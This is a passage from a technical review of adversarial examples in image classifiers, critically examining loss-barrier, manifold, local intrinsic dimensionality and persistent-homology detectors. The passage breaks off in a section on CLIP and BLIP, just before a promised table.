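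This is only weak evidence against the idea that content causes the barriers found by Vrabel and colleagues. Level Set Traversal stays in high-confidence areas, which favours end points without barriers. An ordinary attack starts at the terrier and can end at any nearby point that the network labels "goose", even if a barrier separates that point from a real goose.

### Detection from the loss curve

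Vrabel and colleagues use the barriers to detect adversarial inputs. For each class, they choose one natural image with a low loss as a template. The detector computes the loss for the predicted class along the line from the input to that class's template. A nearest-neighbour classifier then compares these losses and the input's logits, sorted by size, with those of known examples.

The detector was tested on a VGG-16 network against five earlier detectors, including one based on local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of the dimension of the data around an input. All the attacks were untargeted. For each attack, the table compares the detector's AUC with that of whichever earlier detector did best on that attack.

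| Attack | Loss curve, CIFAR-10 | Best earlier detector, CIFAR-10 | Loss curve, CIFAR-100 | Best earlier detector, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.768 | 1.000 | 0.728 | 1.000 |
| BIM | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
| PGD | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.952 | 0.997 |
| DeepFool | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.940 | 0.953 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.983 | 0.933 | 0.973 | 0.947 |

Compared with the other detectors, this one did best on Carlini-Wagner images. Vrabel and colleagues claim the same for DeepFool, but on CIFAR-100 one earlier detector was slightly better. They attribute the weaker results on FGSM, BIM and PGD to the fact that these attacks only raise the loss for the correct class, whereas DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner also lower the loss for a particular wrong class, which should produce a clearer barrier. That could explain the low AUC for FGSM, but it fits BIM and PGD poorly, since on CIFAR-10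 the detector detected them about as well as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

Some of the classifier's success may have little to do with barriers. The network's confidence in its prediction determines the loss at the input's end of the curve. A DeepFool image lies almost on the decision boundary, so its curve ends at a loss of about −log 0.5, or 0.69. For a natural image that the network classifies confidently, the curve ends near zero. The classifier could use this difference without the rest of the curve. Vrabel and colleagues found that they could leave out the logits for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images, but the loss at the end of the curve still reflects the network's confidence. Running the classifier on that endpoint loss alone would show how much the barrier adds.

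They also acknowledge that the detector could fail against an informed attacker, which they did not test. Level Set Traversal suggests that an attacker who knew the template could evade the detector by starting from the template and moving towards the image they wanted the network to misclassify. The line from the resulting input back to the template would then probably have almost no loss barrier.

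### Untrained networks and percolation

Vrabel and colleagues suspect that connectedness comes from high-dimensional geometry and doesn't depend on training. They conjecture that in a network with random weights, two inputs with similar outputs are almost always connected by a path along which the output hardly changes, and that exceptions become exponentially rare as n grows.

Their argument uses percolation theory, which began as a model of porous materials. In the model, each cell of a grid is open with probability p, independently of the others. Above a critical value of p, the open cells form one enormous cluster. This value is about 0.59 on a two-dimensional square grid, but it falls roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of dimensions, n, grows, because each cell has more neighbours.

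To apply this to a network, they divide the input space into cubes so small that the output barely varies within each one, and label each cube by its range of outputs. If the labels were independent and each had probability p, the share P of cubes with a given label that belong to the giant cluster would satisfy approximately

P = 1 − e^(−pnP).

For CIFAR-10 inputs and p = 0.01, pn is about 31, so the share of cubes outside the cluster is about e⁻³¹, which is practically zero.

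The weak step is the assumption that the cubes' labels are independent, so Vrabel and colleagues present the result as a conjecture with a proof sketch. They expect the real correlations to help connect regions, because neighbouring inputs tend to have similar outputs. But correlation can also keep regions apart. A smooth function with two separate peaks gives neighbouring cubes similar values, yet any path between the peaks must pass through lower values. Smaller cubes make the independence assumption less accurate, since neighbouring cubes then nearly always share a label.

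The direct evidence is also limited. In an untrained ResNet18 with CIFAR-sized inputs, two rounds of optimisation joined a pair of synthetic images by a path of four segments, with a loss below 0.001 throughout. On an untrained GoogLeNet, the researchers couldn't produce suitable images to connect. As the ResNet18 trained, the loss barriers on straight lines between synthetic images shrank at first, then levelled off and became more variable.

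Swaminathan and Akgün found that loops were much harder to fill in the class regions of untrained networks. Their untrained CIFAR-100 network gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so they subtracted each class's average logit to obtain a range of labels. With this adjustment, their method filled only 877 of 1,520 loops in the untrained networks, compared with all 2,000 in the trained ones. The search may only have run out of refinement steps on the remaining loops, and unfilled loops don't contradict the conjecture, which concerns paths.

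## The data manifold and the dimension of class regions

Class regions fill the whole input space, but natural images occupy only a tiny part of it. Almost every point in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images looks like static. Several theories of adversarial inputs propose that a network works well in the part that natural images occupy, and that attacks succeed by moving an input just outside it.

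### The data manifold

A manifold is a smooth set that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does. It can have far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, shifting, stretching and rotating a picture of the letter A produces a family of images that a few numbers can describe, even if each image has 784 pixels. Researchers expect natural images to lie on or near a low-dimensional set, which they call the data manifold.

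Nobody knows the exact shape of the data manifold, so researchers approximate it, often with an autoencoder. One half of this network compresses an image to m numbers, and the other half rebuilds the image from them. Slightly changing one of the m numbers at a time shifts the rebuilt image in m different directions, which together approximate the manifold around that image. Any perturbation can then be split into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it.

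### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that the decision boundary lies close to the manifold almost everywhere. They picture the manifold as a horizontal sheet in a three-dimensional box, with clusters of red and blue training images on it. A vertical wall between the clusters would separate them, but training reaches an easier solution in two phases. In the clinging phase, the boundary moves close to the sheet. In the slower dimpling phase, it develops shallow bumps that take it just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones.

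The nearest adversarial input to a red image is then a short distance straight down, not across the sheet towards the blue images. This would explain why perturbations are small and look like noise instead of features of the new class. In this model, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples.

The model could also explain a strange 2019 result by Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a new network only on adversarial images, each with its wrong target label, and it still classified many ordinary test images correctly. Suppose that the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the dogs. The attack moves cats down and dogs up by 2ε. The new network's training images are therefore labelled "dog" below the sheet and "cat" above it, and a boundary halfway between the sheet and these images is in the same place as the first network's.

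Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks with two or three input dimensions. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits their model, but the distance was already small before training, and any network that becomes more sensitive to its inputs could produce the same curve.

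The dimples must also be consistent with measurements of boundary curvature. A boundary that passes under a red cluster and rises through the sheet before the next blue one bends towards the red images. Fawzi and colleagues and Paiton and colleagues, however, found that boundaries near natural images bend away from them on average. These findings don't strictly contradict the model, because the average covers thousands of directions and the model describes only those along the manifold.

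### Are the perturbations unusually perpendicular?

The model predicts that adversarial perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the manifold, but in high dimensions most random perturbations are too. In an n-dimensional input space, a random perturbation is on average about √(n/m) times as long as its component along an m-dimensional manifold. Shamir and colleagues compared this ratio with the one for PGD perturbations. They also ran PGD with every step confined to the manifold and measured how much longer the resulting perturbations were than those from unconstrained PGD.

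| Dataset | m | Ratio, random direction | Ratio, PGD | Length of on-manifold attack relative to ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the perturbations were less aligned with the manifold than random directions were, but on MNIST and ImageNet they were more aligned with it. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can classify it well, but they have no such explanation for ImageNet.

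Leaving the manifold makes an attack several times shorter, as the last column shows, but this isn't strong support for the model because a flat boundary with no dimples would give nearly the same numbers. If the shortest perturbation is perpendicular to a flat boundary and is R times as long as its part along the manifold, an attack confined to the manifold has to be R times as long as that perturbation. The last two columns nearly match, so the on-manifold attack is longer mostly because it searches only m of n dimensions.

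The approximate manifolds are also crude. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Shamir and colleagues trained the autoencoders on only two classes. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the PGD perturbations had lengths of about 0.30 and 0.15. The mean squared errors they report imply smaller distances, about 0.55 and 3.9, but these are still larger than the perturbations. Such an approximation can be used to compare directions, but not to tell whether an adversarial image is further from the true manifold than its source.

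### Adversarial inputs on the manifold

A synthetic dataset avoids this problem. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations, shears and changes of size. Because they knew the exact process, they could search all the images it could produce with a given letter and font for the one closest to an adversarial input. The search almost always returned the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. A random perturbation would have done so too, because the process has only about six adjustable numbers while each image has 784 pixels, and so typically only about 9% of the perturbation's length would lie along the manifold.

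Stutz and colleagues then attacked the adjustable numbers instead of the pixels, so every result was a properly formed letter. An image counts as an on-manifold adversarial input if it fools the network while its original label remains the most probable one under the true data distribution. Such inputs existed, though they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial inputs. Stutz and colleagues also found them for handwritten characters, clothing and faces, using generative networks to approximate the manifold of each class. The changes were often meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8. Some of the images from these real datasets may lie slightly off the true manifold, which was a particular problem for the faces.

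As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial inputs are test errors that an attacker has searched for. Adversarial inputs therefore typically lie off the manifold, but not always, so a detector that measured distance from the manifold would miss some.

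### Training gradients to follow the manifold

If networks are vulnerable because they respond to changes off the manifold, training them to ignore those changes should make them less vulnerable. Bell and colleagues tested this on a manifold they built from MNIST. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and projected every image onto the subspace spanned by 28 components. The digits stayed recognisable, and a simple network still classified 92% of them correctly.

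Since the subspace is flat and known exactly, it is easy to project a gradient onto it. Write ∇ for the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input, and P(∇) for its projection. The alignment ratio is

‖∇‖ / ‖P(∇)‖.

It equals 1 if the gradient lies entirely within the subspace, and would be about 5.3 for a random direction. Bell and colleagues added the ratio to the training loss, multiplied by a weight α:

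loss = L + α‖∇‖ / ‖P(∇)‖.

The experiment compared four networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,568 units. One was trained normally, one with the penalty, one with adversarial training under an l∞ limit of 0.1, and one with both. The penalty and adversarial training each brought the gradients closer to the subspace, and the penalty had a slightly larger effect.

The penalty made the network slightly more robust to FGSM and PGD, but Bell and colleagues considered the gain against PGD too small to call the network robust. Adversarial training helped considerably more. Combining the two improved robustness to FGSM further, but not to PGD. Bell and colleagues suggest that a linear description of the manifold may be enough to defend against a one-step linear attack but not against an iterative one.

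The better-aligned network was easier to fool, which is evidence against alignment as the main source of robustness. One likely reason is that the ratio ignores the gradient's size. Doubling every gradient leaves the ratio unchanged but roughly halves the distance to the boundary. The penalty also applies only at the training images, while PGD recomputes the gradient after every step away from them.

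### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Instead of measuring the direction of a perturbation, one can estimate the dimension of the data around each input. If points fill an m-dimensional space evenly, the number within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to rᵐ. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within r of the input x. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of x is the limit of

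r·F′(r) / F(r)

as r shrinks to zero, which equals m if F(r) is proportional to rᵐ. With a finite sample, one can estimate it from the distances r₁, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −[ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

Suppose that the data lie along a line and that an input on the line has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The logarithms of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4 average −0.59, and the negative reciprocal of this average gives an estimated dimension of 1.7. (The estimate isn't exactly 1 because it uses only four neighbours.) If the input moves 3 units off the line at a right angle, the distances to the same neighbours become 3.16, 3.61, 4.24 and 5, and the estimate rises to 4.2. It rises because the distances are now more similar, as they would be in a higher-dimensional space.

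Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed that adversarial inputs have higher LID because they lie off the manifold and their neighbours are likely to come from more than one class. In a two-dimensional illustration, they placed a normal and an adversarial point, each with 50 neighbours at the same average distance. Measures of density could not distinguish the points, but the estimated LID was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

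The example above exaggerates the effect in pixel space, where an attack barely moves the input. A sideways step as short as Roth and colleagues' perturbations on CIFAR-10 changes the distance to the nearest neighbour by only about 0.3%. Ma and colleagues therefore measured LID in the activations of the network's layers, which an attack changes much more. The activations of adversarial inputs had significantly higher LID, and the difference grew in deeper layers.

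One detector is a classifier trained on the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of adversarial, natural and noisy images. The LID of each image is estimated at every layer from its 20 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 images. The detector generally outperformed earlier ones on five attacks and three datasets. The attacks used default settings, and higher-confidence attacks were left for future work.

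### Where the LID detector fails

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector in 2018 using high-confidence adversarial images. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, then tested whether training the detector on such images would fix this weakness. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting that controls how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the others. The table shows results for a detector trained on the same attack and setting used in testing, and for one trained on a mixture of five settings.

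| Confidence setting | AUC, MNIST | Detected, MNIST | AUC, CIFAR-10 | Detected, CIFAR-10 | Detected after mixed training, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 59% | 0.99 | 89% | 45% |
| 20 | 0.79 | 37% | 0.83 | 43% | 43% |
| 40 | 0.82 | 49% | 0.83 | 40% | 42% |

The detector worked well only for CIFAR-10 images with the lowest confidence, and after mixed training it no longer worked well even for those. Another attack, which also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, was harder to detect. Even at the lowest confidence setting on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 43% or 65% of this attack's images, depending on how the attack chose among successful perturbations. Lu and colleagues don't give false positive rates for these figures.

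These results fit poorly with the idea that LID rises because an input leaves the manifold. If that were the reason, a more confident attack, which usually needs a larger perturbation, should raise LID further and be easier to detect. A likelier explanation is that a low-confidence image sits between the clusters that different classes form in the network's layers, and has neighbours from several of them. A more confident attack would move the image into the wrong class's cluster, where its surroundings look ordinary. Noise tests and step counts also have trouble detecting images deep inside the wrong class's region.

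Lu and colleagues also made adversarial images on one network and tested the detector on another. Some of the low detection rates are misleading because the second network still classified most of the images correctly. On CIFAR-10, for example, the detector flagged only 1% of the lowest-confidence Carlini-Wagner images, but the network classified 96% of them correctly. The detector did fail on MNIST, where it flagged only 31% of the images from the second attack at the highest confidence setting, even though they reduced the network's accuracy to less than 2%.

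### The dimension of a class region

LID describes the data around one input. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead estimate the dimension of everything that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for class c:

{x : p(c | x) > p₀},

where p₀ is usually 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly take a step that raises log p(c | x), clipping the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. They stop when the probability passes p₀.

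They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues λⱼ of the covariance matrix, which give the variance along perpendicular directions:

participation ratio = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ².

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If two directions have variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is only 1.2, because nearly all the spread is along one of them.

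The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension from the ratio of the distances to a sample's second and first neighbours. In m dimensions this ratio exceeds t with probability t⁻ᵐ. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of points in two dimensions, but for only about one point in a million in 20 dimensions. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with m, so Salvatore and colleagues treat large estimates as lower bounds.

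| Network | n | Participation ratio, natural images | Participation ratio, class region | Two-neighbour estimate, natural images | Two-neighbour estimate, class region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | not measured | not measured |
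| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so for this model the set contains every image whose features have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with those of a written description. Natural images typically reach about 0.3. A string of random letters gave a set of practically the same dimension as a meaningful description did, and samples from both sets looked like noise.

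Salvatore and colleagues call the gap in dimension between natural images and class regions "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They propose that this misalignment causes adversarial vulnerability. If the region for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog should be close to it. Paiton and colleagues found close boundaries in many perpendicular directions, which is consistent with this proposal.

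They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Networks with higher accuracy under attack had class regions of lower dimension, down to a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. At least seven ImageNet networks showed the same trend. In the most robust networks, samples from a few classes looked like recognisable animals. In one network with 71% accuracy under attack, these included deer, dogs and horses, from regions with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

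The relation is loose, though. An adversarially trained network with 43% accuracy under attack had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class. So a network can become much more robust while some of its class regions still extend in almost every direction.

### Dimension and distance in an ellipsoid

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the class region with a filled ellipsoid of m dimensions, placed at random in the n-dimensional cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

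(n − m)/6 + max(0, √(m/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes.

The 6 arises because the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in n − m of the directions, so each of these adds 1/6 to the squared distance. Together they give the first term, (n − m)/6, which shrinks steadily as m grows. In the other m directions, the random image typically lies √(m/6) from the centre, and only the part of that length beyond the ellipsoid's radius adds to the distance.

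In simulations with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The formula gives only 11 in the second case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and ignores its short axes.

Even the simulated distance is about 7, whereas a distance of 0.25 was enough to change the label of almost every CIFAR-10 image in Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network. High dimension brings the ellipsoid closer, but not nearly as close as real adversarial inputs. Size and position also matter, because a ball with a radius of 0.01 can have all 3,072 dimensions and still be far from nearly every point.

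### Does the sampling produce the result?

The samples begin as noise that varies equally in all n directions. If gradient ascent barely moves them, they will still vary in nearly all n directions when it stops, whatever the shape of the class region.

For N samples of noise alone, with equal variance in all n dimensions, the measured participation ratio is about 1/(1/n + 1/N). With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and the million samples that Salvatore and colleagues used, this is 3,063, almost exactly their result for the ordinary network. For ImageNet-sized noise it is about 131,000 with a million samples, and higher with more. A rough calculation for the two-neighbour method gives about 480 for CIFAR-10-sized noise and 3,500 for ImageNet-sized noise, close to the values in the table.

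The measurements for non-robust networks are therefore hard to distinguish from measurements of the starting noise. Starting from natural images would probably give a very different result for the same network, because the perturbations needed would be tiny. The samples would still look like natural images and have a participation ratio nearer 10 than 3,000. Salvatore and colleagues did run the ascent from natural images, but only to compare distances, which were slightly shorter than those from noise.

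If a network's probabilities vary continuously, any image with p(c | x) above 0.9 has a small ball around it where this remains true. Apart from the limits on pixel values, every class region therefore has all n dimensions, in robust and non-robust networks alike. The participation ratio measures how evenly a particular set of samples spreads out, which depends on how one draws them, so better sampling would not reveal a single true dimension.

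The samples still provide evidence about distance, because each one belongs to the class region. Nearly every noise image is close to an image that an ordinary network confidently classifies as "cat", and to another that it confidently classifies as "truck". In robust networks, the ascent has to move the noise much further, with squared distances of up to about 600.

This also affects the correlation across the 18 networks. Samples that hardly move keep the high dimension of the noise, while samples that move a long way towards similar patterns lose it. Dimension and distance therefore partly measure the same thing, so the link between them is weak evidence that one causes the other. Training could also explain both, because adversarial training directly increases the distance an image must move.

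Other choices may have influenced the estimates. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with obscured gradients, needed a different optimiser or added noise for some others, and couldn't complete the sampling for one class in each of two networks. They also note that gradient ascent tends to push pixels towards extreme values. None of this is likely to reverse the trend, but it makes the exact dimensions for the robust networks less certain.

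### The effect of larger images

Another line of theory blames the dimension of the input space itself. In a high-dimensional cube, almost all the volume lies near the edge of any region that fills less than half of it. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues uses this to show that an image from such a class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial input within l2 distance ε, with probability at least

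1 − U·e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere in the cube. If the images were spread evenly, U would be 1, and more than 99% of them would have an adversarial input within a distance of 1, however many pixels they had.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked in June 2026 whether real images are spread out enough for the theorem to apply. For each class in their three datasets, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the principal components, and calculated

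λ = −ln(volume) / n.

If λ is constant, the volume shrinks exponentially with n. Here it shrank even faster, because λ rose from an average of 0.80 for the seed photographs at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. With images packed this tightly, U is at least e^(λn), and the theorem is uninformative unless the mean squared change exceeds λ/π. At 96 × 96 pixels this threshold is 0.93, close to the change needed to turn a black image white.

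The exact values of λ are uncertain because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had to expand a few hundred original photographs per class to at least 30,000 by rotating, cropping and filtering them. But the margin is so large that the theorem almost certainly can't explain why these networks are vulnerable. A robust classifier might exist for such data. It requires tightly packed classes, but the classes must also be far enough apart.

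The total l2 length of the perturbation needed for a 90% success rate rose with image size on all three datasets, both for the ordinary ResNet-50 and for the most robust network at each size. On the food photographs, it grew from about 2.0 at 64 × 64 pixels to 5.2 at 400 × 400, even though the change per pixel shrank.

Their targeted attacks start from natural images, so they test more directly than the dimension estimates whether every class region comes close to every image. In practice, the attacks could reach any target class from any source class. At 400 × 400 pixels, a targeted attack needed on average 2.3 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one, so the perturbation was only 1.5 to 2 times as long. For the most difficult target class, the perturbation was at most about 2.5 times as long.

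Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that this extra cost vanishes as n grows. They assume that every class region keeps a fixed minimum share of the cube and that the density of each class stays bounded, though their own measurements contradict the second assumption. The measured cost fell steadily with image size for the food photographs, but for the AI-generated pictures it was higher at 400 × 400 pixels than at 64 × 64. They leave open whether the vulnerability comes mainly from the geometry of high-dimensional space, the distribution of real images or the design of the networks.

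## Persistent homology of network activations

Persistent homology, a method from topology, records which parts of a network or dataset are connected and how strongly, whereas local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how activations spread out around a single input. In 2017, a detector based on persistent homology flagged nearly all the adversarial digits in a test on one small MNIST network. Two 2025 studies found clear differences between batches of natural and adversarial inputs in image-text models and large language models. But much of the difference seems to lie in simpler quantities, such as the distances between activations.

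### Births and deaths

Suppose a tiny network has five neurons, a to e, and five connections with strengths 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. As a threshold falls from above 9, each connection appears when the threshold reaches its strength.

| Threshold | Connection that appears | Connected pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a–c | {a, c} |
| 7 | b–d | {a, c} and {b, d} |
| 5 | c–e | {a, c, e} and {b, d} |
| 3 | d–e | {a, b, c, d, e} |
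| 1 | a–d | {a, b, c, d, e}, now with a loop |

A piece is born when its first connection appears, and it dies when it merges with an older piece. Here {b, d} is born at 7 and dies at 3, so its lifetime, or persistence, is 4. The piece that starts as {a, c} is born at 9 and never dies. A persistence diagram plots each piece as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other. The last connection closes a loop through a, c, e and d without merging any pieces. Persistent homology can track loops in the same way.

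Bell and colleagues measured a different kind of persistence, the noise level up to which an input keeps its label. The pieces here are groups of neurons rather than parts of a class region.

If the connection between d and e had strength 6 instead of 3, e would join {b, d} first, and that piece would die at 5. The point (7, 3) would move to (7, 5). The Wasserstein distance between two diagrams is the smallest total movement needed to match their points, which is 2 in this case. A point without a good partner can be matched with a piece of zero lifetime. A stability theorem guarantees that, in the best matching, no point has to move further than the largest change in any connection's strength. A large change in the diagram therefore requires a large change in at least one connection.

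### From an input to a graph

To apply persistent homology to a neural network, researchers build an activation graph for each input. If neuron u has activation h and feeds neuron v through a weight w, the edge between them has strength |h·w|. For example, an activation of 2 and a weight of −3 give an edge of strength 6. The absolute value makes strong suppression count as much as strong excitation. A convolutional layer applies the same filter weights at every position in the image, and each position adds its own edges.

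The graph's neurons and weights are the same for every input, but the activations change the edge strengths and therefore the persistence diagram. In a simple feedforward network, edges join only neighbouring layers, so the graph has no triangles to fill in a loop, and loops remain once they form. Most of this work therefore covers only connected components.

### The first detectors

Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, tried the method on an MNIST network with one convolutional and two fully connected layers. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make 450 low-confidence adversarial images with an average l2 size of 1.83, and 450 high-confidence ones with an average of 3.54. For each image they kept the strongest 1% of edges in each layer, computed the connected pieces and discarded those with short lifetimes.

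Two of their detectors compare the neurons in the remaining pieces with those that natural images of each class typically use. One flags an image if the best-matching class is not the predicted one, and the other flags an image that matches all the classes unusually well on average. Two simpler detectors use the average strength and the number of the remaining edges. The table gives each detector's results at its best lifetime cut-off, calculated from the published error counts.

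| Detector | Low-confidence images flagged | Natural images flagged | High-confidence images flagged | Natural images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-matching class | 95.6% | 22.7% | 98.7% | 13.6% |
| Average match | 87.1% | 10.0% | 97.6% | 10.0% |
| Average edge strength | 93.6% | 7.3% | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Number of edges | 97.8% | 4.0% | 100% | 3.1% |

All four detectors did better on high-confidence images, whereas Lu and colleagues found that the LID detector caught fewer of them on MNIST. But the results depend heavily on the cut-off. When Gebhart and Schrater lowered it from 0.1 to 0.05, the detection rate on low-confidence images fell from 97.8% to 64.9% for the edge counter and from 87.1% to 7.1% for the average match. Each set of adversarial images also came from only 50 source images.

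The best detector only counts edges, so it is unclear how much the topology contributes. If an attack made every activation 20% larger, every lifetime would also grow by 20%, and more pieces would pass a fixed cut-off even though the pattern of connections had not changed. Counting the strong edges without computing homology would have been a useful comparison.

Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the method to Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and PGD attacks. They trained a classifier to recognise an image's class from its connected pieces, then applied it to 2,000 adversarial images, all of which the original network had misclassified.

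| Network | Network accuracy, natural images | Accuracy from pieces, natural images | True class recovered, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 97.6% | 89.3% | 70.3% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 88.8% | 89.1% | 83.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ReLU | 90.0% | 89.3% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sigmoid | 80.2% | 80.0% | 73.3% |

Gebhart and colleagues take this as evidence that the activation graph preserves the content of the original image. They are probably right, but the graph includes the edges from the pixels to the first layer, which an attack barely changes. A classifier that used only the pixels might recover the true class just as often.

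Gebhart and colleagues also found that, depending on the network, 80% to 100% of adversarial images had more edges in their pieces than their source images did. They found no sign that the added edges also appear in the pieces of natural images from the target class, as they should if the attack worked by imitating that class. They conclude that attacks disrupt the structures that the original image activates instead of adding those of the new class. As a control, they added random noise of the same length as each perturbation. The noise changed the pieces differently, so the size of the perturbation alone can't explain the result.

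### Diagrams compared with raw edge strengths

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, tested more directly whether the diagram adds anything. Since one can remove most of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, they suggested that natural inputs depend on a few well-trained connections, while attacks exploit the neglected ones. They therefore kept only the edges whose weights had grown least in magnitude during training. Unlike Gebhart and colleagues, they examined the same edges for every input.

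Their detector classifies single images by comparing persistence diagrams. They tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using small LeNet networks and ResNets, and generated the adversarial inputs with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary Attack. For comparison, they gave another classifier the raw strengths of the same edges. They also ran the LID detector and one based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for each class, relative to their usual spread.

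The diagrams gave a higher AUC than all three alternatives, except on CIFAR-10, where the results were similar to those of the earlier detectors. The raw edge strengths did about as well as the earlier detectors on the LeNets but poorly on harder problems. These results are the best evidence that a topological summary can help with single images.

It doesn't show that the connections between pieces matter, though. Every finite birth and death in such a diagram is the strength of some edge, as 9, 7 and 3 are in the small example, so the diagram is partly a short list of edge strengths that ignores which neurons they belong to. A histogram of the same strengths would also ignore the neurons, and a classifier could use it much more easily than the full list. If the histogram performed as well as the diagram, the advantage would come from summarising the edges, not from topology.

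An unusual natural image might also produce an unusual diagram. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses activation graphs to detect inputs unlike the training data. A detector built to catch attacks could therefore wrongly flag natural inputs of this kind, and testing it only on ordinary images from the same dataset would not reveal the problem.

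### Batches of images in CLIP and BLIP

Recent studies mostly apply persistent homology to a cloud of points, each representing the activations for one input. The threshold is now a distance, and it rises instead of falling. Every point starts as its own piece, and two points connect when the threshold reaches the distance between them. For example, three points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line merge at thresholds 1 and 2. The lifetimes add up to 3, the length of the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the points.

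Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments*, applied this to CLIP and to BLIP, a similar model that also matches images with text. For a cloud X, they add up a power α of the lifetimes of its features in each dimension i (0 for pieces, 1 for loops):

Persᵢ(X) = Σ (death − birth)^α.

They then take the difference between the totals for the images and the texts, and add these differences over all dimensions.

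Vu and colleagues gradually replaced natural images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with adversarial versions of the same images. The measure rose steadily for nearly all models and attacks. Since the adversarial versions show the same pictures as the originals, a difference in content can't explain the rise. For FGSM, the measure instead peaked when the batch contained both kinds of image. Vu and colleagues suggest that FGSM images form new clusters, so a mixed batch has more clusters than a pure one. A second measure, which compares diagrams at several scales, rose for CLIP on CIFAR-10 but fell for CLIP on ImageNet, so the direction in which it changes is not a general sign of attack.

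They attribute the rise to attacks changing the highest-scoring class without moving the image into the tight cluster that natural images of that class form. In simulations, more scattered points had a longer minimum spanning tree. Connected pieces were generally more useful for detection than loops and cavities. The main signal is therefore the spread of the batch, which a simpler measure such as the average distance to the nearest neighbour might also detect.

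To detect attacks, Vu and colleagues added topological features to SAMMD, an existing statistical test of whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. The test runs on batches of 50 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and batches of 100 for ImageNet, with a false positive rate of about 5% per batch. The table shows how much the features improved its accuracy against PGD.

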